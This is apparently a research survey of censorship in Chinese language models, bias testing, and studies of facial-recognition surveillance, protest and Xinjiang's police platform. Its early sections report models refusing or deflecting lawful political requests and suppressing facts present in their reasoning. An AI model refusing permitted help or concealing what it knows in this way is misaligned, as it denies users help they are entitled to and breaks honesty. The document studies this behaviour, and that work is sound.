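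### The basic experiment

Researchers ask Chinese and foreign models the same questions in Chinese and in English. They repeat each question because a model's answers vary, then classify the answers by fixed rules. Most studies record whether the model refused to answer, and some also record the answer's length and accuracy.

Suppose a model is asked to identify Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in prison. The reply "Sorry, I can't discuss that" counts as a refusal. An answer that says only that he was a writer is true but suspiciously short, and one that gets the basic facts wrong counts as inaccurate.

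A model may refuse to answer for reasons other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) covers questions about political figures, and some of the answers it counts as refusals stated that the model had no information about the person. Researchers therefore add harmless questions to measure how often a model fails to answer for non-political reasons.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Most models answered the full set in 100 separate conversations.

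| Model | Year tested | Questions refused, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% |

The Chinese models also generally gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. The two groups differed less clearly in accuracy. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%. In one error, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

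Thirty of the questions covered less sensitive subjects, on which a censored Chinese search engine also gave information. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. If weaker technology or different customers were the main cause of the gap, it should have been similar on both kinds of question.

Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, and three of the four Chinese models they tested date from that year. Later studies were needed to show whether the pattern persisted.

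### Current models

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The researchers wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Kimi, for example, supplied a detailed plan when asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

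| English requests refused | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Expressing an opinion only | 32.6% | 0.5% |

These rates are higher than Pan and Xu's partly because the models were asked to help with a petition rather than to provide a fact. Comparing each model's refusals across locations is more informative. A generally cautious model would refuse to help with the petition wherever it was set, but the Chinese models refused mainly when it was set in China.

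The second pattern in the table fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated some criticism of the government but suppressed posts that could lead people to act together. The models also restricted organising more than opinion, even when the request supported the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise pro-government action, compared with 23.6% of requests to express a pro-government opinion.

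The models were also less selective than the human censors in that research, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to mobilise people. In a separate test, three of the four models correctly labelled such requests as not mobilising people about 95% of the time, so they could recognise the distinction but did not apply it consistently. Liu and colleagues point out that this harms the government, which learns about corruption and failed policies partly from citizens' complaints.

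The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measures how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. This can catch slanted answers that a count of refusals would miss. According to NIST (2025), DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models tested for comparison. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

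CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost. Political scientist Solomon Messing compared nine current models, including V4 Pro, using another AI model to judge pairs of answers. V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. The ranking does not show how large the differences are, but it gives no sign that newer DeepSeek models have become more neutral.

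Political restrictions seldom interrupt routine work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) covers 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models to answer questions about company reports. Only 18 refusals (0.08%) remained in the final data, and the main trigger was the name of a Chinese political leader in the text. Some refusals had no obvious political reason. For example, Kimi K2.6 declined six questions about Nintendo when the researchers used its developer's own service.

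### Pictures and omissions

A model can also censor by describing something but leaving out the important part. *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), tested this with 200 images. Most showed sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement) and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, and the rest were controls. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Chinese models to describe each image and explain its likely meaning, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese.

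When shown pictures of Tiananmen, the Chinese models tended to omit words such as "crackdown" and "reform". Ernie, GLM and Qwen more often used language about order and unity. When asked in English about one photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, Ernie mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group, but when asked in simplified Chinese, it warned the user to resist "cults".

Word counts are weaker evidence than refusals because the researchers chose the words, and a short description may omit "crackdown" for reasons other than censorship. ASPI's results for DeepSeek have this problem. ASPI tested a small version of the model, and Ryan and colleagues could not tell whether the model was avoiding the history or failing to recognise it.

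### Differences between languages

Most of the studies found more censorship in Chinese than in English, but the size of the difference varied. Pan and Xu found higher refusal rates in Chinese for every model, although language mattered much less than where the developer was based. CAISI's results for Kimi show a much larger difference between the two languages. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), which discusses a test of 50 sensitive questions, also describes a stronger official slant in Chinese.

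*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by contrast, reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical refusals and official answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese to more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. A filter on the chatbots' own services might explain this, since it can block a subject in any language.

The choice of measure also affects the result. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese and found that the gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank by 42 percentage points. But evasive answers, such as advice to use official channels, rose from 2% to 23% of political answers. Counting only refusals would therefore have overstated how helpful the models were in Chinese. Liu and colleagues used AI models to code these Chinese answers and describe this coding as preliminary.

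### Where the censorship enters

A model can acquire political restrictions at several stages, and each requires a different test.

| Possible source | How it would work | Test that can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Censored training text | Censors deleted the facts before the developer collected the text | Check whether the model can produce the facts at all |
| Official training text | The model learns phrases and opinions from state media | Train copies of one model on different texts |
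| Later training | The developer rewards refusals or official answers | Compare versions from before and after this stage |
| Filter on the service | Separate software blocks a question or an answer | Run the same model on different companies' servers |

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of them by excluding those sites.

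The team then trained Llama 2, an American model with little Chinese in its original training data, further on different sets of Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a smaller effect. This is the best causal evidence on the effect of training text because the researchers controlled which text was added. The experiment shows that state-scripted text can make a small model's answers more favourable, but not how much such text explains DeepSeek's or Qwen's behaviour.

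Some Chinese text collections are deliberately political. According to Ryan and colleagues, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory filtered its WanJuan collection to match "mainstream Chinese values". DeepSeek used WanJuan to train the image model that ASPI tested. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that an association linked to the CAC had released another collection, drawn heavily from state media and policy documents. One of its files mentioned Xi Jinping 86,314 times. Most companies do not disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to know which of them use this collection.

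**Later training.** Missing facts cannot explain every refusal, because DeepSeek's R1 had relevant information that was removed before it answered. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning with the answers for 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the relevant terms than the answer did.

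The training that turns a base model into a chatbot probably changed how Alibaba's Qwen2.5 processes sensitive questions about China. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the internal signals of the model's base and chatbot versions. After researchers adjusted the base model to match the chatbot on harmless text, the two still differed sharply on those questions. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such difference. The experiment cannot establish that Alibaba intended the change.

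A comparison of two DeepSeek models provides similar but weaker evidence. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 censored only about 13% of them. Some drop was inevitable because the prompts were chosen for R1's censorship, but selection alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

ASPI found its clearest evidence of what causes refusals by running the same models on different servers. On Alibaba's international cloud, Qwen answered fewer than 30% of prompts with sensitive images, and error messages warned of "inappropriate content". On an American company's servers, it answered 98% in English, 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese. So Alibaba's service must have caused most of the missing answers, while the refusals that remained in Chinese probably came from the model itself.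 GLM answered almost everything on an American host, so its refusals came mainly from a filter on the hosting service.

Alibaba's filter was also crude. In a control group of prompts that mainly showed protests unrelated to China, including Black Lives Matter marches, Qwen answered every prompt on the American host but only 85% on Alibaba's cloud.

Foreign developers who download a model get anything in its weights, but not the company's filter. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them built on Chinese models by other developers. None was completely free of official Chinese framing. The tests were qualitative, so they show that the slant can survive further development but not how often it does.

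None of these experiments proves that regulation caused the restrictions, although the legal duty to block such content makes it a likely cause. Pan and Xu found that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study released before the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, refused the fewest questions. This suggests that regulation played a role, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, which could explain its few refusals equally well.

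### Are the tests themselves biased?

A Chinese model will look worse if researchers ask it only about Tiananmen and Xinjiang than if they ask about a broad range of subjects. Asking only about sensitive subjects is a reasonable way to find out whether censorship exists, but it cannot measure how often an ordinary user encounters it. Pan and Xu's less sensitive questions and ASPI's control images partly address this problem. Liu and colleagues address it better because they change only the place in a request and keep the subject the same.

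In another test, the researchers matched 58 harmful political requests with non-political ones of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger on the political requests, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Comparisons between the two countries' models can therefore depend on which American models researchers choose.

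The political views of the people who code the answers matter most when the coding involves judging accuracy or slant. Two people can usually agree that "I can't help with that" is a refusal. Liu and colleagues had two people check 480 answers without seeing the original coding, and the results closely matched. Pan and Xu's automatic coding agreed with other evaluations more than 90% of the time on refusals but matched human judgments only 83% of the time on accuracy.

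Several of the testers also have an interest in the result. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, the Human Rights Foundation paid for ASPI's report, and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded Colville and colleagues. Their broad findings are still credible because academics who used different questions reached similar ones. CAISI's talking-point scores deserve more caution because they depend on its own list of Party narratives.

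Models change faster than journals publish, so an exact percentage for a 2023 model is a poor guide to current models. The general pattern has held in models from 2023 to 2026, but nobody has a good measure of whether it is growing stronger. For instance, CAISI expanded its question set between its DeepSeek and Kimi reports, and it warns that the scores are not directly comparable.

American models have political slants too, including on China. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, most of them American. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to write flyers or poems criticising governments and leaders in countries that restrict speech, and 14% for freer countries. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of those restrictions apply. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part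 case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material.

State media may also influence American models through their training data. Osmonbekov reports that when Waight and colleagues asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, both figures would be about 50%.

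American models are therefore not a neutral standard, but the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment still refused requests about China almost four times as often as the American ones. If Chinese state media has made American models more cautious about China, comparing the two groups would understate the effect of Chinese censorship.

Chinese developers also have good reason to want their own tests, because American ones often neglect Chinese language and culture. The China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes two widely used Chinese tests, C-Eval and CMMLU, which include exam questions on literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules. CMMLU also has a section on "security study", which includes China's military. A high CMMLU score can therefore reflect both cultural knowledge and familiarity with the government's view of security.

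### Social bias

Tests for social bias often use questions whose only right answer is "it is impossible to tell". In an invented example, a man from Henan and a man from Shanghai are in a shop when a phone disappears, and the model has to say who took it. There is an old stereotype in China that people from Henan are dishonest. A model that keeps choosing the man from Henan has probably learned this stereotype.

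Huang and Xiong's *CBBQ* (2023) contains more than 100,000 questions of this kind across 14 categories, including gender, region, ethnicity and household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official home. All ten Chinese models they tested showed strong bias in some categories. Models with extra training in following instructions could sometimes avoid harmful answers.

Another method is to ask a model to describe groups of people. Geng Liu, Carlo Bono and Francesco Pierri (2024) collected more than 30,000 descriptions of 240 groups in Chinese society from Ernie, Qwen and Baidu's search engine. Qwen and the search engine produced negative descriptions more often than Ernie did, and both language models repeated some offensive stereotypes.

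Direct comparisons with foreign models are rare. *Flames* (2023), a Chinese-language test by researchers in Shanghai, used 2,251 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from Chinese and American models. Claude had the best overall score, with about 63% of its answers harmless, compared with 39% for GPT-4. All the models did poorly on fairness, which suggests that Chinese and American models shared this weakness, but the models tested are now several generations old.

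These studies used different models and questions, so their scores cannot be combined into a ranking by gender, region, ethnicity or occupation. On gender and work, Zhang and Kuhn's job-board experiment provides firmer evidence of unequal treatment, although it tested recommendation software, not chatbots.

The political tests offer some indirect evidence about ethnic bias. When ASPI showed models pictures of Uyghur protests, Ernie, GLM and Qwen used the government's language of terrorism and "deradicalisation". For pictures about Tibetan independence, Ernie and Qwen very often stressed national unity or condemned the movement, which GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did. The pictures showed political causes, so the results do not show how the models would describe a Uyghur nurse or a Tibetan student, but they suggest that members of an ethnic group may get hostile answers when they ask about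 their own grievances.

### Does passing the safety assessment predict lower bias?

There is no published evidence that passing the CAC's assessment makes a model less biased. The CAC publishes only successful filings, without scores, so researchers can't compare models that passed with models that failed. *CBBQ* tested models released before the assessment existed. Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen had both completed filing by 2024, when the study of group descriptions found more negative content from Qwen than from Ernie. Models that pass can therefore have different levels of bias, as one would expect from the assessment's average pass mark.

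A set of test questions for checking compliance with the safety requirements is a better guide to models' political behaviour. Fudan University and a state standards institute released it in 2024, and Ryan and colleagues found that it classes "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. Liu and colleagues found that current Chinese models refused such requests when they concerned China.

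Refusals can also distort a bias score. A chatbot that declined every question about Uyghurs would get a perfect score on a test that counted only insults, but it would not help a Uyghur graduate with a complaint about a discriminatory job advertisement. A fairer test would pair that request with an identical one from a Han Chinese graduate and compare how much help each received, before and after the model's safety training.

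## Statistical studies of surveillance and protest

A chatbot that refuses to help with a petition makes protest a little harder to organise, but a camera network that can identify everyone who turns up is a much stronger form of control. Economists have compared records of protests, police contracts and software releases to test whether Chinese authorities use AI in this way. There is good evidence that police buy more facial recognition technology after unrest and that the contracts help AI companies grow, but weaker evidence that the technology then reduces protest.

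### The data behind "AI-tocracy"

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether AI and autocratic government strengthen each other. They proposed a cycle in which unrest leads local officials to buy facial recognition, the technology helps them prevent further unrest, and the contracts give companies money and data to develop better AI.

To test this, they combined three kinds of records for China's prefectures, the level of government between province and county. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports worldwide, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To track purchases, they searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 between facial recognition companies and police or other public security bodies. One 2018 contract required a company to supply a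 city police department in Heilongjiang province with a system covering at least 30 million people.

To measure innovation, they counted the software products that 7,837 facial recognition companies had registered with the industry ministry. They trained a model to classify the software as made for government or commercial customers, and it was correct about 72% of the time.

The table gives the main results, with 95% ranges calculated from the paper's standard errors. Each range covers the values reasonably compatible with the data. A standard deviation measures how much a number usually varies.

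| Effect | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI contracts after unrest rises by one standard deviation | +0.20 standard deviations | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| The same effect, estimated from weather | +0.38 standard deviations | 0.21 to 0.54 |
| Effect of protest-friendly weather where police have more AI | 25% smaller | 0% to 49% smaller |
| Software products in the two years after a contract | +10.7 | 3.5 to 17.9 |
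| Commercial products among these | +5.1 | 0.4 to 9.8 |
| Chance that a company starts exporting | +3.2 percentage points | –0.3 to 6.7 |

### Unrest and police purchases

Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture with itself at different times, after removing nationwide changes. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest is about 18 events in a quarter, a serious outbreak for most places. After a rise of that size, police signed about 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and returned towards normal afterwards.

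Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer new officers and gave a larger share of them desk jobs. These changes suggest that departments were using the technology rather than just buying it to impress their superiors.

However, something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A building boom, for example, might lead to land disputes and also give the local government more money to spend. The researchers therefore used weather as a source of chance variation.

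Suppose workers in two similar Chinese cities are angry about unpaid wages on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm keeps workers in one city at home, while workers in the other march. The storm has nothing to do with either city's plans to buy facial recognition. If, across many such cases, the cities with better weather for protests buy more of the technology in the next quarter, the unrest is probably the reason.

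An algorithm selected the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, such as thunder, rain, visibility and air pressure, and their combinations. The resulting estimate was almost twice the simple one, but it depends partly on how the method randomly divides the data. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 100 different random settings, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the simple estimate of 0.20. The simple estimate is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect.

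The method also assumes that weather affects purchases only through unrest. A severe storm could violate that assumption by damaging old cameras or straining the city's budget. Controlling for local income and government revenue made little difference to the result, which reduces the concern about budgets. Other procurement data show that local governments spend more on digital surveillance after collective action, especially when it is violent.

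### Do the purchases reduce protest?

Police buy the most AI where they expect the most unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it can't show whether it reduces protest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that favors protest led to less unrest in places where police already had more facial recognition than in places where they had less.

If such weather would normally add 10 events in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, the estimate implies that it would add about 7.5 in a prefecture one standard deviation above the average. On a measure that combines AI with cameras, the same difference reduces the number to about 4. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, perhaps because footage is of little use against a crowd until police can identify the people in it.

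The main estimate is compatible with anything from a large reduction in unrest to almost none. The result is statistically clearer in some versions of the analysis, including those that account for differences in population. It is also clearer for the combination of AI and cameras.

Another weakness is that the amount of police AI, unlike the weather, did not vary by chance, so prefectures with a lot of it might have been better at preventing protest for other reasons. The researchers checked several, including police hiring, earlier unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion, and none explained the result. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest, which is some evidence that the result is specific to police AI. However, the estimate for police AI is so imprecise that chance could account for much of the difference between the two kinds of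 AI.

### Could censorship explain the result?

Reports of protest can fall even when the number of protests doesn't. Suppose 100 protests take place in each of two cities. Journalists report 40 in the first but only 30 in the second, where the police have bought facial recognition and also become better at keeping protests out of the news. The data would show 25% less unrest in the second city, a difference about the size of the main estimate.

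Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, which can help the central government find out what local officials are hiding. They found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They also compared their counts with reports from sources such as Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster that Chinese censors do not control, and found very similar levels.

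These checks make it unlikely that censorship produced the whole pattern, but they don't rule out the problem in the example. General censorship would lower the counts everywhere, but the result would be misleading if censorship increased specifically where police had more AI. Overall counts could match another source even if that happened. GDELT must also miss many small protests, since 9,267 events over seven years come to only about four a year per prefecture, and a typical prefecture has millions of residents.

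The procurement records also have gaps. According to ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance*, local governments do most of the buying, often for projects ordered by the central government, and a full account is hard to compile because the authorities tend to withhold information. If police are especially secretive about purchases after unrest, the study may understate how strongly they respond to it.

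### Police contracts and innovation

The evidence that police contracts help AI companies is stronger. *AI-tocracy* found that companies that won their first police contract after local unrest released about 49% more software over the next two years. Their output had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers, such as shops that want to recognise visitors. The effect on exports may be large but is less certain, because only about 1% of these companies sold their products abroad.

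Winning any government contract might help a company, so the researchers also compared firms with police contracts to firms that won contracts from other public bodies in places with recent unrest. The firms with police contracts released about 10 more products. The difference fell to 4, with a range that includes zero, when the researchers accounted for company and contract size. When they used weather to predict unrest, the difference was also about 4, but with less uncertainty.

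Access to data may explain much of the advantage that companies gain from police contracts. Facial recognition improves when a company can train it on many images of the same people from different angles, which police cameras supply. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested this explanation in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022). They compared companies whose first police contract was "data-rich", meaning that the prefecture had more cameras per resident than the median, with companies whose first contract was "data-scarce". Both groups had police contracts, so the prestige or political connections that come with a contract should not explain the difference between them.

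Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts produced 1.9 more commercial products than those with data-scarce contracts (95% range 0.8 to 2.9), a 20% increase on their earlier output. They also produced 2.9 more products for government (1.7 to 4.2), a 52% increase. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts, although companies with data-rich contracts tended to be older and better funded.

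The number of cameras is only an indirect measure of the data a company received, because the contracts do not show exactly what police shared. Companies with data-scarce contracts also released more commercial software afterwards, so surveillance data account for only part of the growth. The number of products is a poor measure of their quality, but the results were similar when Beraja and colleagues counted only major releases.

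Autocracy may also hold back innovation. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes surveillance data as a possible subsidy to AI companies but weighs this against the harm that repression and censorship do to research and creativity. *AI-tocracy* cannot show which effect is larger, because it covers only facial recognition. For instance, police demand could have drawn engineers and investment away from medical AI, and these data would not show it.

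### Exports of surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international AI deals from 2008 to 2021 for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the world's 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

China's deals were split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries. Because mature democracies are generally richer and buy more advanced technology of most kinds, an even split does not rule out a political pattern. The researchers therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and genetic technology. On this measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy (95% range 2 to 42). The corresponding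 American figure was close to zero.

Chinese aid did not explain the difference. American companies' voluntary limits on sales probably did not either, since the pattern also appears, though more weakly, in deals made before 2018, when Microsoft became the first of three American companies to announce such limits.

Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation raised the chance of a deal that year by 7 percentage points, though the 95% range runs from –1 to 15. When the researchers allowed for trends in each country, the estimate rose to between 9 and 10 points and became more certain. They found no similar pattern for American surveillance AI or for mature democracies, but imports of Chinese weapons rose during unrest.

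It is much less clear that the technology makes other countries more autocratic. Election quality fell more in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but it also tended to fall in those that bought American surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government seeking more control may both weaken elections and buy surveillance, so neither necessarily causes the other. Of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest, 1 became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. With so few countries, that difference could easily be due to chance.

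The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, so secret deals are missing. The researchers know the value of only about 5% of the deals, and their main analysis records whether two countries traded, not how much. A signed contract also doesn't show how the buyer used the system.

### Newer work on deterrence and prevention

Research since *AI-tocracy* helps explain why cameras and facial recognition might have different effects. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, describes earlier findings on surveillance and protest as inconsistent, partly because researchers grouped different technologies together. Visible cameras encourage people to restrain themselves or move out of view, while algorithms that identify people allow the authorities to intervene. As the title suggests, the paper gives more weight to intervention than to deterrence,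 which fits the finding that cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), the sociologist Han Zhang argues that police and "grid workers", who each monitor a small neighbourhood, must follow up what the technology detects. Governments used to have few ways to check whether these workers patrolled and reported. The same software could therefore have very different effects in two cities, depending on how well each city manages its staff.

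The effects may also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two pilot surveillance projects in China and found that people complied more with the authorities at first, but that the effect weakened as they got used to the surveillance and reassessed the risk of disobeying. If protesters react the same way, a study that follows a city only briefly will overstate the lasting effect.

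Surveillance could even encourage dissent. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also help citizens coordinate when they have access to public information. China's censorship limits that access, so surveillance is probably less likely to encourage dissent there than in a country with a free press. But censorship did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when people demonstrated against Covid restrictions in several cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, despite their dense camera networks.

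Surveillance may affect public services too. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a government with little information about its opponents has to keep the whole population content with broad benefits. Once it can identify individual opponents, it can repress them at lower cost and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance at different times and found that surveillance increased arrests of activists and reduced the provision of public goods. This challenges the official promise that AI will benefit everyone, although the systems Xu studied are older than the current programmes to widen access.

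### Cameras and crime

Police have ordinary reasons to buy surveillance equipment, and cameras seem to reduce crime. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Keeping an eye on the villain* that between 2014 and 2019, crime fell faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crime committed in public view. They estimated a cost of about $6,373 per crime prevented, which they consider good value.

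Cities with more crime may install more cameras, which would hide any benefit in a simple comparison. Ma and colleagues therefore looked at which cities had camera manufacturers before the expansion, because those cities tended to install more cameras for reasons unrelated to their crime rates. The results could still be misleading if these cities differed in other ways. For example, some are technology centres where people may have switched from cash to mobile payments earlier, leaving pickpockets less cash to steal.

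Studies from Latin America make the effect on crime more credible. In *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, Gómez, Mejía and Tobón examined a programme in Medellín, Colombia, that placed cameras almost at random. Both crimes and arrests fell, although the police had no extra capacity to monitor the cameras and could not use the footage in prosecutions. The cameras must therefore have worked mainly by deterring offenders.

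Ecuador's ECU911 network is a closer comparison because the Chinese companies CEIEC and Huawei supplied most of its 4,300 cameras, according to World Finance's *Surveillance cameras have become one of China’s most valuable exports*. *Crime and Video Surveillance* reports that the network reduced crime by about 12% overall, although some offenders moved to streets without cameras. Exported surveillance technology can therefore benefit residents.

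Surveillance cameras may not make everyone feel equally safe. In China, a 10% increase in camera spending per person was associated with a 0.2-unit rise in residents' sense of safety, according to *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*. *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*, from the Oxford Department of Sociology, reports that migrants from elsewhere in the country felt safer only if they also had strong social ties.

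These findings are compatible with *AI-tocracy*. A visible camera may be enough to deter a thief, who wants to avoid attention, but protesters usually want attention, and the camera matters less to them than the chance that police will identify them later.

### From facial recognition to newer AI

The data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, before chatbots and AI agents became widespread, so its findings may not apply to them. Facial recognition companies depended heavily on images that the state controlled. Language models learn mostly from text, much of it public, and their developers can earn money from hundreds of millions of ordinary users, so police contracts are probably less important to these developers.

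Political control gave facial recognition companies customers and data, but censorship requires chatbot developers to filter their training data and test their models with thousands of questions, and it delays launches. A study of language models might therefore find that political control slows innovation, the opposite of the result for facial recognition.

However, the effect on protest could become stronger. A system that processes both language and video could search footage from a written description, summarise reports from many neighbourhoods and suggest whom to question. This would reduce the work of police and grid workers. Existing studies cannot measure this effect because they cover earlier technology.

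### Development, surveillance and intent

Police contracts have worked as a form of industrial policy in facial recognition, whether or not officials planned them that way. The same spending gave the state more capacity for surveillance and helped companies develop products for shops and other businesses. This links state-led development to social control, but Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its success in AI mainly to repression.

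The link also does not prove that development requires surveillance. In *AI-tocracy*, police contracts signed in calmer periods also led to more commercial software, so companies could benefit without a political motive behind the contracts. If the main benefit to companies is access to data, a government could in principle support other kinds of AI by sharing medical or traffic data under strict privacy rules.

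The studies provide little evidence about intent. Beraja and colleagues call a police contract "politically motivated" if it followed a quarter with above-median unrest, but they acknowledge that they cannot observe the motive. After a violent protest, a police chief might buy facial recognition to find people who had injured others, to frighten peaceful critics, or to show superiors a quick response. All three purchases would look the same in the data. The data are good evidence that unrest influences what local police buy, but not that national leaders designed AI policy around repression. Evidence of that has to come from official plans, internal documents and the design of the systems.

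The original purpose of a surveillance system may not matter much once it is in place. Shi and Xu (2024), in *Surveillance Cameras and Resistance*, studied a middle school in northern China that installed cameras for security and soon began using them for other purposes. Police face similar temptations and have far more power than a school. Facial recognition that a city buys to catch thieves can later help police find protesters, unless the law limits how they use it and someone outside the police can enforce those limits.

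## Investigations of surveillance systems

Leaked files, software code and contracts reveal more about the purpose of surveillance than counts of police purchases do, because they contain instructions that officials and engineers wrote for their own use. The best-documented case is Xinjiang, a region in north-west China with almost 26 million people, about 45% of them Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group. Officials there have questioned people about their electricity use or a relative's new phone number after police software prompted them to. Evidence from the rest of China is patchier. China has no single "social credit score" for every citizen, although this is the Chinese system best known abroad.

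### The Xinjiang platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system that gathers data about Xinjiang's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is the most detailed account of how it works. The group obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app to find out what data it handled and what instructions it displayed to users.

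Officials enter some data by hand during home visits, street checks and interviews in detention camps. The app prompts them for a person's height, blood type, relatives, bank account, and religious and political status, among other things. More data come from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity records and parcel deliveries. Machines at some checkpoints also collect the identifying codes of phones without their owners' knowledge. The platform links all this to each person's national ID number and looks for irregularities.

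| What the platform detects | What the official has to find out |
|---|---|
| Unusually high electricity use | Whether the person has bought an appliance, is renovating, is a farmer or owns suspicious tools |
| Someone other than a car's registered owner buying petrol for it | Why that person is using the car |
| A phone, ID card or car that has dropped out of the records | The reason, such as travel, illness, a repair or detention |
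| Someone who has stayed abroad "too long" | The purpose of the trip, contacts abroad and any suspicious content on the person's phone |
| A relative with a new phone number | Why the relative got it |

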